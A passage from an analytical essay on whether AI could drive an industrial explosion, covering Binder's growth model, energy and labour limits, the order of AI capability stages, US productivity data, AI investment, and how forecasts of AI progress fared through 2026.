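The calculation also assumes that factories keep using 2017 methods, which suit an economy where labor is expensive and borrowing is cheap. An automated mine doesn't need offices or a canteen, and there is little reason to build machines that last 30 years when the economy is growing fast. Some older methods would also become attractive again, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which used more workers than a modern one but less machinery per ton of steel. With changes like these, Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months, before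 allowing for consumption. He calls this part of the work a "grab bag" of uncertain effects, and the estimate deserves less confidence than the one-year figure.

### From today's factories to automated ones

No economy has the right mix of industries to begin growing this fast. If the automated sector started at a thousandth of the size of the whole economy and doubled every year on its own, it would take ten years to match it. The existing economy could speed this up by supplying the sector with machines and materials.

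Binder models that transition with a simpler table of 71 industries and an imaginary planner who divides each industry's output between consumption and new capacity. At first, investors bid against each other for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods become more expensive. Idle factories start up again, and more people may work in manufacturing. Robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Electricity output grows more slowly because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. It doubles in about four years and again in another two.

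Assuming a planner is optimistic, because real investors make mistakes. They might build too many robot factories and too few transformers, and then have to wait for the grid to expand. Four years is therefore better read as a limit set by the equipment than as a forecast.

### Construction time, energy and minerals

A half-built factory produces nothing, and in an economy that doubles every year, waiting is expensive. In the one-good example, a delay of L years changes the growth rate to the solution of

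g = 0.70 · e^(−gL)

A six-month delay lengthens the doubling time from 1.0 to 1.3 years, and a two-year delay lengthens it to 2.0 years. Delays also reduce the benefit of better technology. If every machine produced enough to double the 0.70, the doubling time with a two-year delay would fall from 2.0 to 1.4 years instead of halving.

Binder assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The average delay for a building is about half its construction time, because many of the materials arrive late. Most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. His assumption is reasonable for a car plant but optimistic for a chip factory, which needs a long period of adjustment after construction.

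Energy is a more serious constraint. Building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning coal instead would be disastrous for the climate. These are Binder's doubling times for a fully electric economy with plants running day and night, at the costs expected in 2030:

| Energy source | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.9 |
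| Nuclear | 1.4 |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 1.5 |

These figures leave out construction delays and consumption. Adding both at roughly the rates in Binder's earlier steps gives a doubling time of about three and a half years for solar or nuclear power. Growth would still be over 20% a year, but much slower than the headline figure. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of storage is too little for a reliable solar grid, and Binder agreed.

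Minerals seem less of a problem. Copper is the bulk metal most likely to run short, because the average copper content of ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% now. Binder estimates that mining a ton of copper would take 3.3 times as much capital in an economy ten times as large. But mining is only about 1% of output, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. Iron, the main material in a machine-building economy, is plentiful.

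However, industry-wide averages can hide an indispensable input. Readers of the series suggested that advanced chips might be one, because the machines that make them are complex and slow to build. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital and that expanding the industry's production could make up for long lead times. He also said he had not studied the question in detail and might have missed a bottleneck inside a larger sector. A small share of capital is weak evidence against a bottleneck, since an input can be cheap today and still stop production if its supply can't grow.

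The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects on more theoretical grounds that models of explosive growth need output to rise at least in proportion to capital. If output rises even slightly more slowly, growth eventually fades. In Binder's model, doubling every industry doubles output because each industry gets twice as much of everything it needs. But land, ore and sunlight don't double, so the force of the objection depends on how soon they become scarce.

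*On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) argues that resources would become scarce quickly, because more efficient machines tend to be used so much more that total energy consumption rises. Growth does have a limit, since an economy that produced much more energy than the Earth receives from the Sun would make the planet too hot to live on. But Forethought thinks world energy use could increase 1,000 to 10,000 times before reaching that limit. That is 10 to 13 doublings, which is enough for explosive growth.

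### Work that still needs people

Binder argues that a few tasks only people can do would not hold back growth for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. He expects that AI would have found ways to automate the remaining tasks by then.

The arithmetic is correct if everyone can do the remaining work and lives near it, but the journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts this. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he points out that if robots do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there to do the last 1%. An unemployed accountant in Ohio couldn't do it unless he moved and retrained. Twenty-fold growth also takes only about four doublings, so if each takes two years, the economy would have less than a decade to automate the remaining work.

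Lee and his opponent in that debate, Ajeya Cotra of METR, disagree about when AI could keep its factories, mines and power stations growing if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. This is a stricter condition than an industrial explosion requires. Industry could expand very quickly long before AI meets it, with millions of people still doing the jobs that machines can't.

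### Whether AGI would bring capable robots

Binder's tables show how fast an automated economy could grow, but not whether robots will be able to run one. Vasco Grilo, who reposted the interview with Binder in Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thinks the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is.

Binder argues that intelligence is the main thing robots lack. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate through machines, so a machine with a competent controller can already do skilled work. Amputees have farmed and welded with a simple two-fingered hook. An AI that could do every remote job, including engineering and animation, would also have much of the spatial reasoning and real-time control that a robot needs. Factories could then redesign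 their work for machines, for example by fixing a drill directly to a robot's arm so that the robot doesn't need fingers to pull a trigger.

These examples are good evidence for fixed workplaces where someone has chosen the equipment to suit the job, but weaker evidence for climbing telephone poles or moving through crawl spaces, which Lee lists among the work that still needs people. He thinks human hands have a sense of touch that today's robots can't match, and that repair costs are another major problem. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every week may never be worth buying. He expects 10 to 20 years between a working prototype and hundreds of millions of cheap, durable robots. Sidewalk delivery robots worked well when he saw them six years earlier but still aren't everywhere.

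The repair problem would reduce Binder's growth rate less than it would reduce a robot company's profits. A robot that lasts a tenth as long is roughly equivalent to one that costs ten times as much, and Binder's test with higher costs suggests the economy could withstand that, but only if other robots can do the repairs. Lee's slow timetable is also based on conditions in which people do the engineering and companies need each product to make money. Abundant AI engineers might shorten it considerably.

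Factories also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because it is profitable, and that a capable enough AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Her answer is more convincing for a gradual transition, where AI can learn alongside experienced staff, than for a sudden one.

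### Who would buy the output

In an essay, the Foundation for American Innovation also asks who would buy all these goods. It gives the example of a pizzeria that grows until people are sick of pizza. If the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, the foundation argues, production would exceed consumption and profits would collapse, leaving the equivalent of China's empty cities.

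Binder replies that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is a little over three doublings, so if output doubled every two years, this demand would last about seven years. People would also need the money to buy the goods, which depends on who owns the machines. After those seven years, growth would need other buyers, and readers of the series suggested governments in an arms race or people trying to remake the world to fit an ideology. Weak consumer demand could therefore end an industrial explosion, but it probably wouldn't prevent one from starting.

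Physical output could double every year while GDP grew much more slowly. Suppose physical goods make up a fifth of GDP and become free and unlimited, while human services stay scarce. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is one half and nobody changes jobs, GDP rises by only 25%, because the goods become so cheap that they add little to it. Binder measures machines, materials and energy instead of their value, since those determine how many houses or weapons a country can make. Modest GDP growth is therefore compatible with an enormous expansion of factories, at least until robots take over services too.

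### Whether governments would stop it

Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion but not stop it. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in a neighboring state, and if the United States gave them up, China might not. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production, and therefore far more weapons. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian countries might have an advantage at this stage, which could let a country that lost the race to AGI win the industrial race.

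Erdil and Besiroglu are less certain. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), they review nine arguments against explosive growth and find most of them unlikely to be decisive, but they leave open how strongly governments would regulate.

Physical industry is also easier to regulate than software. A company can copy a model to another country in an afternoon, but a mine has to be where the ore is, and a power station needs land, water and a grid connection. Governments already control these through permits, and local opposition can delay a single power line for years. A country that felt threatened by a rival might clear these obstacles quickly, as many did in wartime. Without that pressure, permits alone could add years to the delays in Binder's model, which assumes that a robot workforce could build at close to the fastest speeds companies have achieved so far.

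## Whether the stages come in order and the economy keeps pace

The forecast of an industrial explosion assumes a sequence in which AI masters office work, robots follow, and the economy then grows as fast as the machines make possible. The stage schemes suggest a milder version of this sequence, although Lee and a few others let their stages overlap. The milder version combines three claims: each stage depends on the one before, capabilities arrive in the listed order, and the economy changes when capabilities do. Any of these could be true without the others. Two technologies can arrive in a fixed order even if neither depends on the other, and both can arrive without raising output per hour.

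### Robotaxis came before office agents

Dates are enough to check the order of arrival.

| Event | Date | Stage in Huang's 2025 sequence | OpenAI's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors puts the first industrial robot to work | 1961 | None, as it followed a script | None |
| Waymo opens driverless taxi rides to the public in Phoenix | October 2020 | 4 (physical) | None |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | November 2022 | 2 (generative) | 1 |
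| OpenAI releases its reasoning model o1 | Late 2024 | 3 (agentic), in part | 2 |
| Anthropic releases Claude Code 2.0 | September 2025 | 3 (agentic) | About 3 |
| Claude proves the Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | 3 (agentic) | 4 |

The stages did not arrive in Huang's order. Waymo's cars, which belong in his last stage, were carrying public passengers two years before ChatGPT and nearly five years before Claude Code 2.0.

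A defender of the sequence could reply that a stage should begin with general-purpose systems. A Waymo car does one job, which engineers at Google had been working on since 2009, while nobody has yet built a robot that can do household chores in general. On that view, physical AI does come after agents, but the robotaxi no longer has a place in the sequence. Breadth also seems to matter more than whether a task is physical. A company could spend a decade on driving because it is a single activity with one set of rules, whereas office work consists of thousands of small tasks, many with their own software and unwritten customs.

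OpenAI's ordering has been more accurate. Chatbots, reasoners, agents and innovators arrived in the listed order if each level starts with its first convincing example. AlphaFold was helping biologists before ChatGPT existed, but OpenAI presumably meant general systems. The order looks much less clear if each level has to be finished before the next starts.

### The Riemann proof and ordinary work

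The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

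This fits OpenAI's fourth level, systems that help to invent things. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but the level requires only that AI help, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that AI had already solved another Millennium Prize problem in September and hundreds of other open problems by October.

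In the same month as the Riemann proof, Claude Fable 5.2 still failed on most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, such as jewellery design and animation.

The most likely explanation is that proofs are easy to check. Lean checks each step immediately, so errors don't accumulate, and developers can use those checks in training. No program can check whether a client will like an engagement ring. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with a verifiable answer and on open-ended ones. They had leading agents do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. So an AI can settle a question that mathematicians had failed to answer for more than 160 years and still be unable to choose a question, design a study and write it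 up to a professional standard.

A scale that ranks achievements by how hard people find them will therefore often get the order wrong for machines. OpenAI's levels may still come in order within a single field. AI can't produce 17 million lines of checked proof in one reply, so in mathematics it had to be able to work through many steps before it could make discoveries on that scale. It hasn't reached that point in graphic design.

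### What has to come before what

Only some stages depend on the one before. Agents need generative tools, because an agent is a language model inside a scaffold. Waymo's first driverless taxis didn't need chatbots or office agents, but today's more versatile robots build on models trained on text and images. Most definitions of AGI don't require robots.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) make the best case that some of the order is unavoidable, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. They describe three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development, each with a built-in delay:

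| Loop | What AI improves | Delay in each round | Chance that the loop keeps accelerating by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and other software | About three months, to train a new model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | The design of chips and of the equipment that makes them | Many months, to produce enough of the new chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | The number of chips, with robots building and running the factories | Years, to build a factory | About 80% |

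Suppose AI could suddenly do all three kinds of work, and each round in each loop brought the same 50% improvement. If a round took three months for software, a year for chip technology and three years for chip production, after three years software would have been through twelve rounds and be about 130 times better, chip technology would be 3.4 times better, and chip production would have grown by half. Software would therefore come first even though all three loops started together.

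Davidson and colleagues also expect AI companies to automate software first, because these companies have all the data they need about their own work. Chip-making is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from specialist to specialist and experiments need a laboratory. Chip production would come last because it includes mining, transport and construction.

The example's weak point is its assumption of equal gains. A loop accelerates only if doubling the research effort more than doubles the output. For software, each doubling of effort is estimated to produce 1.2 doublings of output, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The software loop is therefore both the fastest and the most likely to slow down. Davidson and colleagues accept that the loops could in principle start in any order.

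Their argument also covers less than a stage scheme does. It gives good reason to expect AI that improves software before robots that build chip factories, but no reason to expect warehouse robots before automated accountants, or the reverse, since neither has to wait for the other's production cycle.

### Why electric factories took forty years

Economists also describe technological change in stages. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) describes the sequence that researchers associate with technologies such as electricity. The technology first gets better and cheaper, then attracts investment and is widely adopted, and finally produces measurable gains in productivity. That order has held fairly well in the past, but the gaps between the steps can be very long.

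The economic historian Paul David gave the standard example in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. In 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery, and they took roughly another two decades to reach half. The big rise in factory productivity came in the 1920s.

Factory owners had good reasons to delay switching to electricity. It was expensive at first, and most of the gain came from new layouts that often required a new building. The old building and its steam engine still worked, so it made sense to wait until they wore out.

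AI should spread faster than that forty-year delay suggests, because a firm can rent it by the month without scrapping anything, and a better model reaches every customer on the day it is released. But the reason for the delay still applies. Firms have to change who does what, and the procedures at a hospital or insurer are about as hard to replace as a steam engine.

### The productivity J-curve

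A long adjustment can also distort the statistics. To use a new technology well, firms have to train staff and redesign their processes. This work is an investment, but accountants record only its cost. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this distortion the productivity J-curve, and Syverson explains it in *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Economic Innovation Group, 2026).

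Suppose a firm of 100 people produces $10 million a year, or $100,000 each. For two years, five of them stop their usual work to redesign the firm around AI. Sales fall to $9.5 million a year, so measured productivity falls by 5%. If the redesign is worth what it costs, the firm still produces $10 million a year, made up of $9.5 million of goods and $0.5 million of new capital, so its actual productivity is unchanged.

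In the third year everyone returns to ordinary work, and the better organisation lifts output to $10.2 million. Measured productivity rises by 7.4%, although the firm produces only 2% more than it did at the start. That 2% is a 20% return on $1 million of unrecorded capital, but it would wrongly appear in total factor productivity (TFP) as more output from the same inputs. Measured productivity is too low at first and too high later, which causes the curve's dip and rise.

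For a whole country, the effect on growth depends on whether this hidden investment is rising. If firms put a steady 1% of their working hours into reorganising, measured output is about 1% too low every year but grows at its normal rate. Measured growth dips while that share rises from zero to 1%.

Syverson and his co-authors found that for earlier technologies the understatement could last well over a decade, with a total error of more than 10%. A lag that long makes it easy to explain away weak figures as a J-curve, but a technology that does nothing would also leave productivity flat. Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote in February that there might or might not be a J-curve for AI, according to Fortune (2026). To find out whether there is one, economists need evidence of the hidden investment, such as hours spent on training and redesign.

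### American productivity since AI arrived

American productivity is growing faster than it did before the pandemic. These figures for output per hour come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), except for the boom of 1995 to 2004, which is Syverson's figure:

| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| 1995 to 2004 | Nearly 3.0% |
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
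| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity growth was especially strong in the third quarter of 2026, at an annual rate of 4.9%, but single quarters are unreliable, and the bureau had first estimated 3.6%. The bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* put growth for the whole year at 2.1%, which the December revision raised to 2.4%.

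The timing counts against AI as the main cause. Syverson dates the faster growth from mid-2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and points to the unusually large number of people who changed jobs or started businesses after the pandemic. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, reach a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. AI could still be contributing now. Baslandze and colleagues estimate that it raised revenue per worker by 0.6% in 2025, which would explain most of the gap between 1.5% and 2.3% if that held nationally. But the gap opened before firms used much AI, so AI could explain most of it now only if an earlier cause had faded.

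Comparing industries gives weak evidence that AI is raising productivity growth. Syverson finds that productivity growth has risen more in industries that use more AI, but the link is weak enough to be chance. The link is more than twice as strong without retailing, where productivity growth rose a lot despite little use of AI. But it is hard to justify leaving out an industry because it doesn't fit the pattern. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Cakir Melek and Miller (2026) find that a few industries account for most of the national improvement and that AI use explains little of it. Soto and colleagues find that productivity was already growing faster in the industries most exposed to AI, so a widening gap would be better evidence of AI's effect than the gap itself.

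Brynjolfsson is more confident. In February 2026 he argued that the take-off was visible, because revised figures showed that America added only 181,000 jobs in 2025, down from 1.46 million the year before, while output kept growing. Hiring stayed weak through the autumn, and Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, reports an average of 63,000 new jobs a month in the third quarter. But output per hour rises whenever output grows and hiring stalls, whether the cause is AI, fewer immigrants or nervous employers.

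The bureau also puts workers' share of output at 52.7%, the lowest since its records began in 1947. The share has been drifting down since about 2000, so the record low does not by itself show that machines are replacing workers, although replacement would be expected to lower it. It is not yet possible to tell from the national data whether AI has made a small contribution or none. Researchers at the San Francisco Fed, quoted by Fortune (2026) in May, compared the situation with the mid-1990s, when a productivity boom had begun but became clear only in retrospect.

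### What the building boom has added

AI's clearest effect on the economy so far is the money spent on it. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) puts the capital spending of five large technology companies at about $97 billion in 2020, over $400 billion in 2025 and a projected $800 billion or more in 2026, which for the first time is more than the cash their businesses bring in. He expects American investment in AI to average 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than canals, railways or electrification took.

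Spending on this scale has raised GDP surprisingly little. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. About three quarters of that went on imports, mostly chips and servers, which don't count towards GDP because they are made abroad. The rest is about 0.3% of GDP, which matches the effect he finds.

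The boom in technology shares adds about the same amount, because people who feel richer spend more. Together the two have raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. If both disappeared, Furman estimates that growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after, well short of a recession. He warns in *What If?* that the model tends to show small responses, so the true effects may be larger.

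A much more dramatic figure from Furman had circulated a year earlier. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports his calculation that nearly all American growth in early 2025 came from investment in data centres and information technology. That calculation only removes the spending from GDP. The newer one also takes out the imports that came with it, and allows for lower interest rates and more spending elsewhere if the boom had never happened. It is the better estimate of how much AI has changed the economy.

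All of these numbers measure demand. A data centre adds to GDP while it is being built, even if nobody ever uses it. The staged views instead predict that AI will let the country produce more with the same people and equipment. Furman sees signs of this but calls them "debatable and not large". So share prices and investment have changed quickly along with AI's capabilities, while productivity, which would make people richer in the long run, has barely changed.

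### Who got the forecasts wrong

Todd's article scores forecasts of AI progress over 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks anyone who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

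| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| When AI solves a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize ones | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that agents finish 80% of the time, by end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
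| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment by now | Not large (most forecasters) | Not large |

The errors shrink towards the bottom of the table, where forecasters were decades out on mathematics, moderately out on use and revenue, and about right on the economy as a whole. This is strong evidence against the claim that the economy changes when capabilities do. If that were true, forecasters who were so wrong about AI's abilities should have been wrong about GDP too. They were about right on GDP partly because a given level of ability has so far had less effect than many of them would have expected.

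Todd argued in a 2025 article that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so he has some stake in the conclusion, though he includes his own misses, such as giving the mathematical breakthrough a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eighteen months is also a short period, and most of the questions concern software and test scores, where AI has been strongest.

Some forecasts were too fast. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI automates its own development during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of its pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. The best-known wrong forecast about jobs was also too fast. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years,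 but hospitals still hire radiologists.

### Two views from November 2026

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. At that point, an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

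Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI may be responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. They take this to mean that AI has multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of reaching that multiple by November at less than 4%.

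METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At the bottom of that range, AI's part would be only about 1.2 times, and the case for 2027 would be much weaker. The forecasts also change a good deal, partly because the forecasters update them often and in public. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's forecast by a similar amount. In August the group's timelines hardly changed, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026). After the record of the past 18 months, it would be unwise to dismiss a forecast just because it gives an early date.

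In an article published the same day, Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI to improve quickly and call it transformative, but they think people and organisations will set the pace of change. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They ask whether regulators could make testing faster, for instance by replacing some of it with computer simulation.

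The two forecasts conflict less than they appear to, because a superhuman AI researcher could arrive inside an AI company in 2027 while hospitals, courts and building sites worked much as before. They disagree mainly about whether AI can do open-ended research, and whether very capable AI would bypass slow institutions or have to wait for them. Evidence on the first question should come soon, because Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer models. If expert reviewers begin to accept the agents' papers, the short timelines will look considerably more likely.

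If AI that can do all white-collar work arrived before 2028, the last stages on the list would also come out of order. AGI, on the definitions that cover only cognitive work, would exist before a robot that could clean an unfamiliar kitchen. Physical delays would remain, so a chip factory started in 2027 would still take years to open, and a drug that AI designed that year would still need trials.
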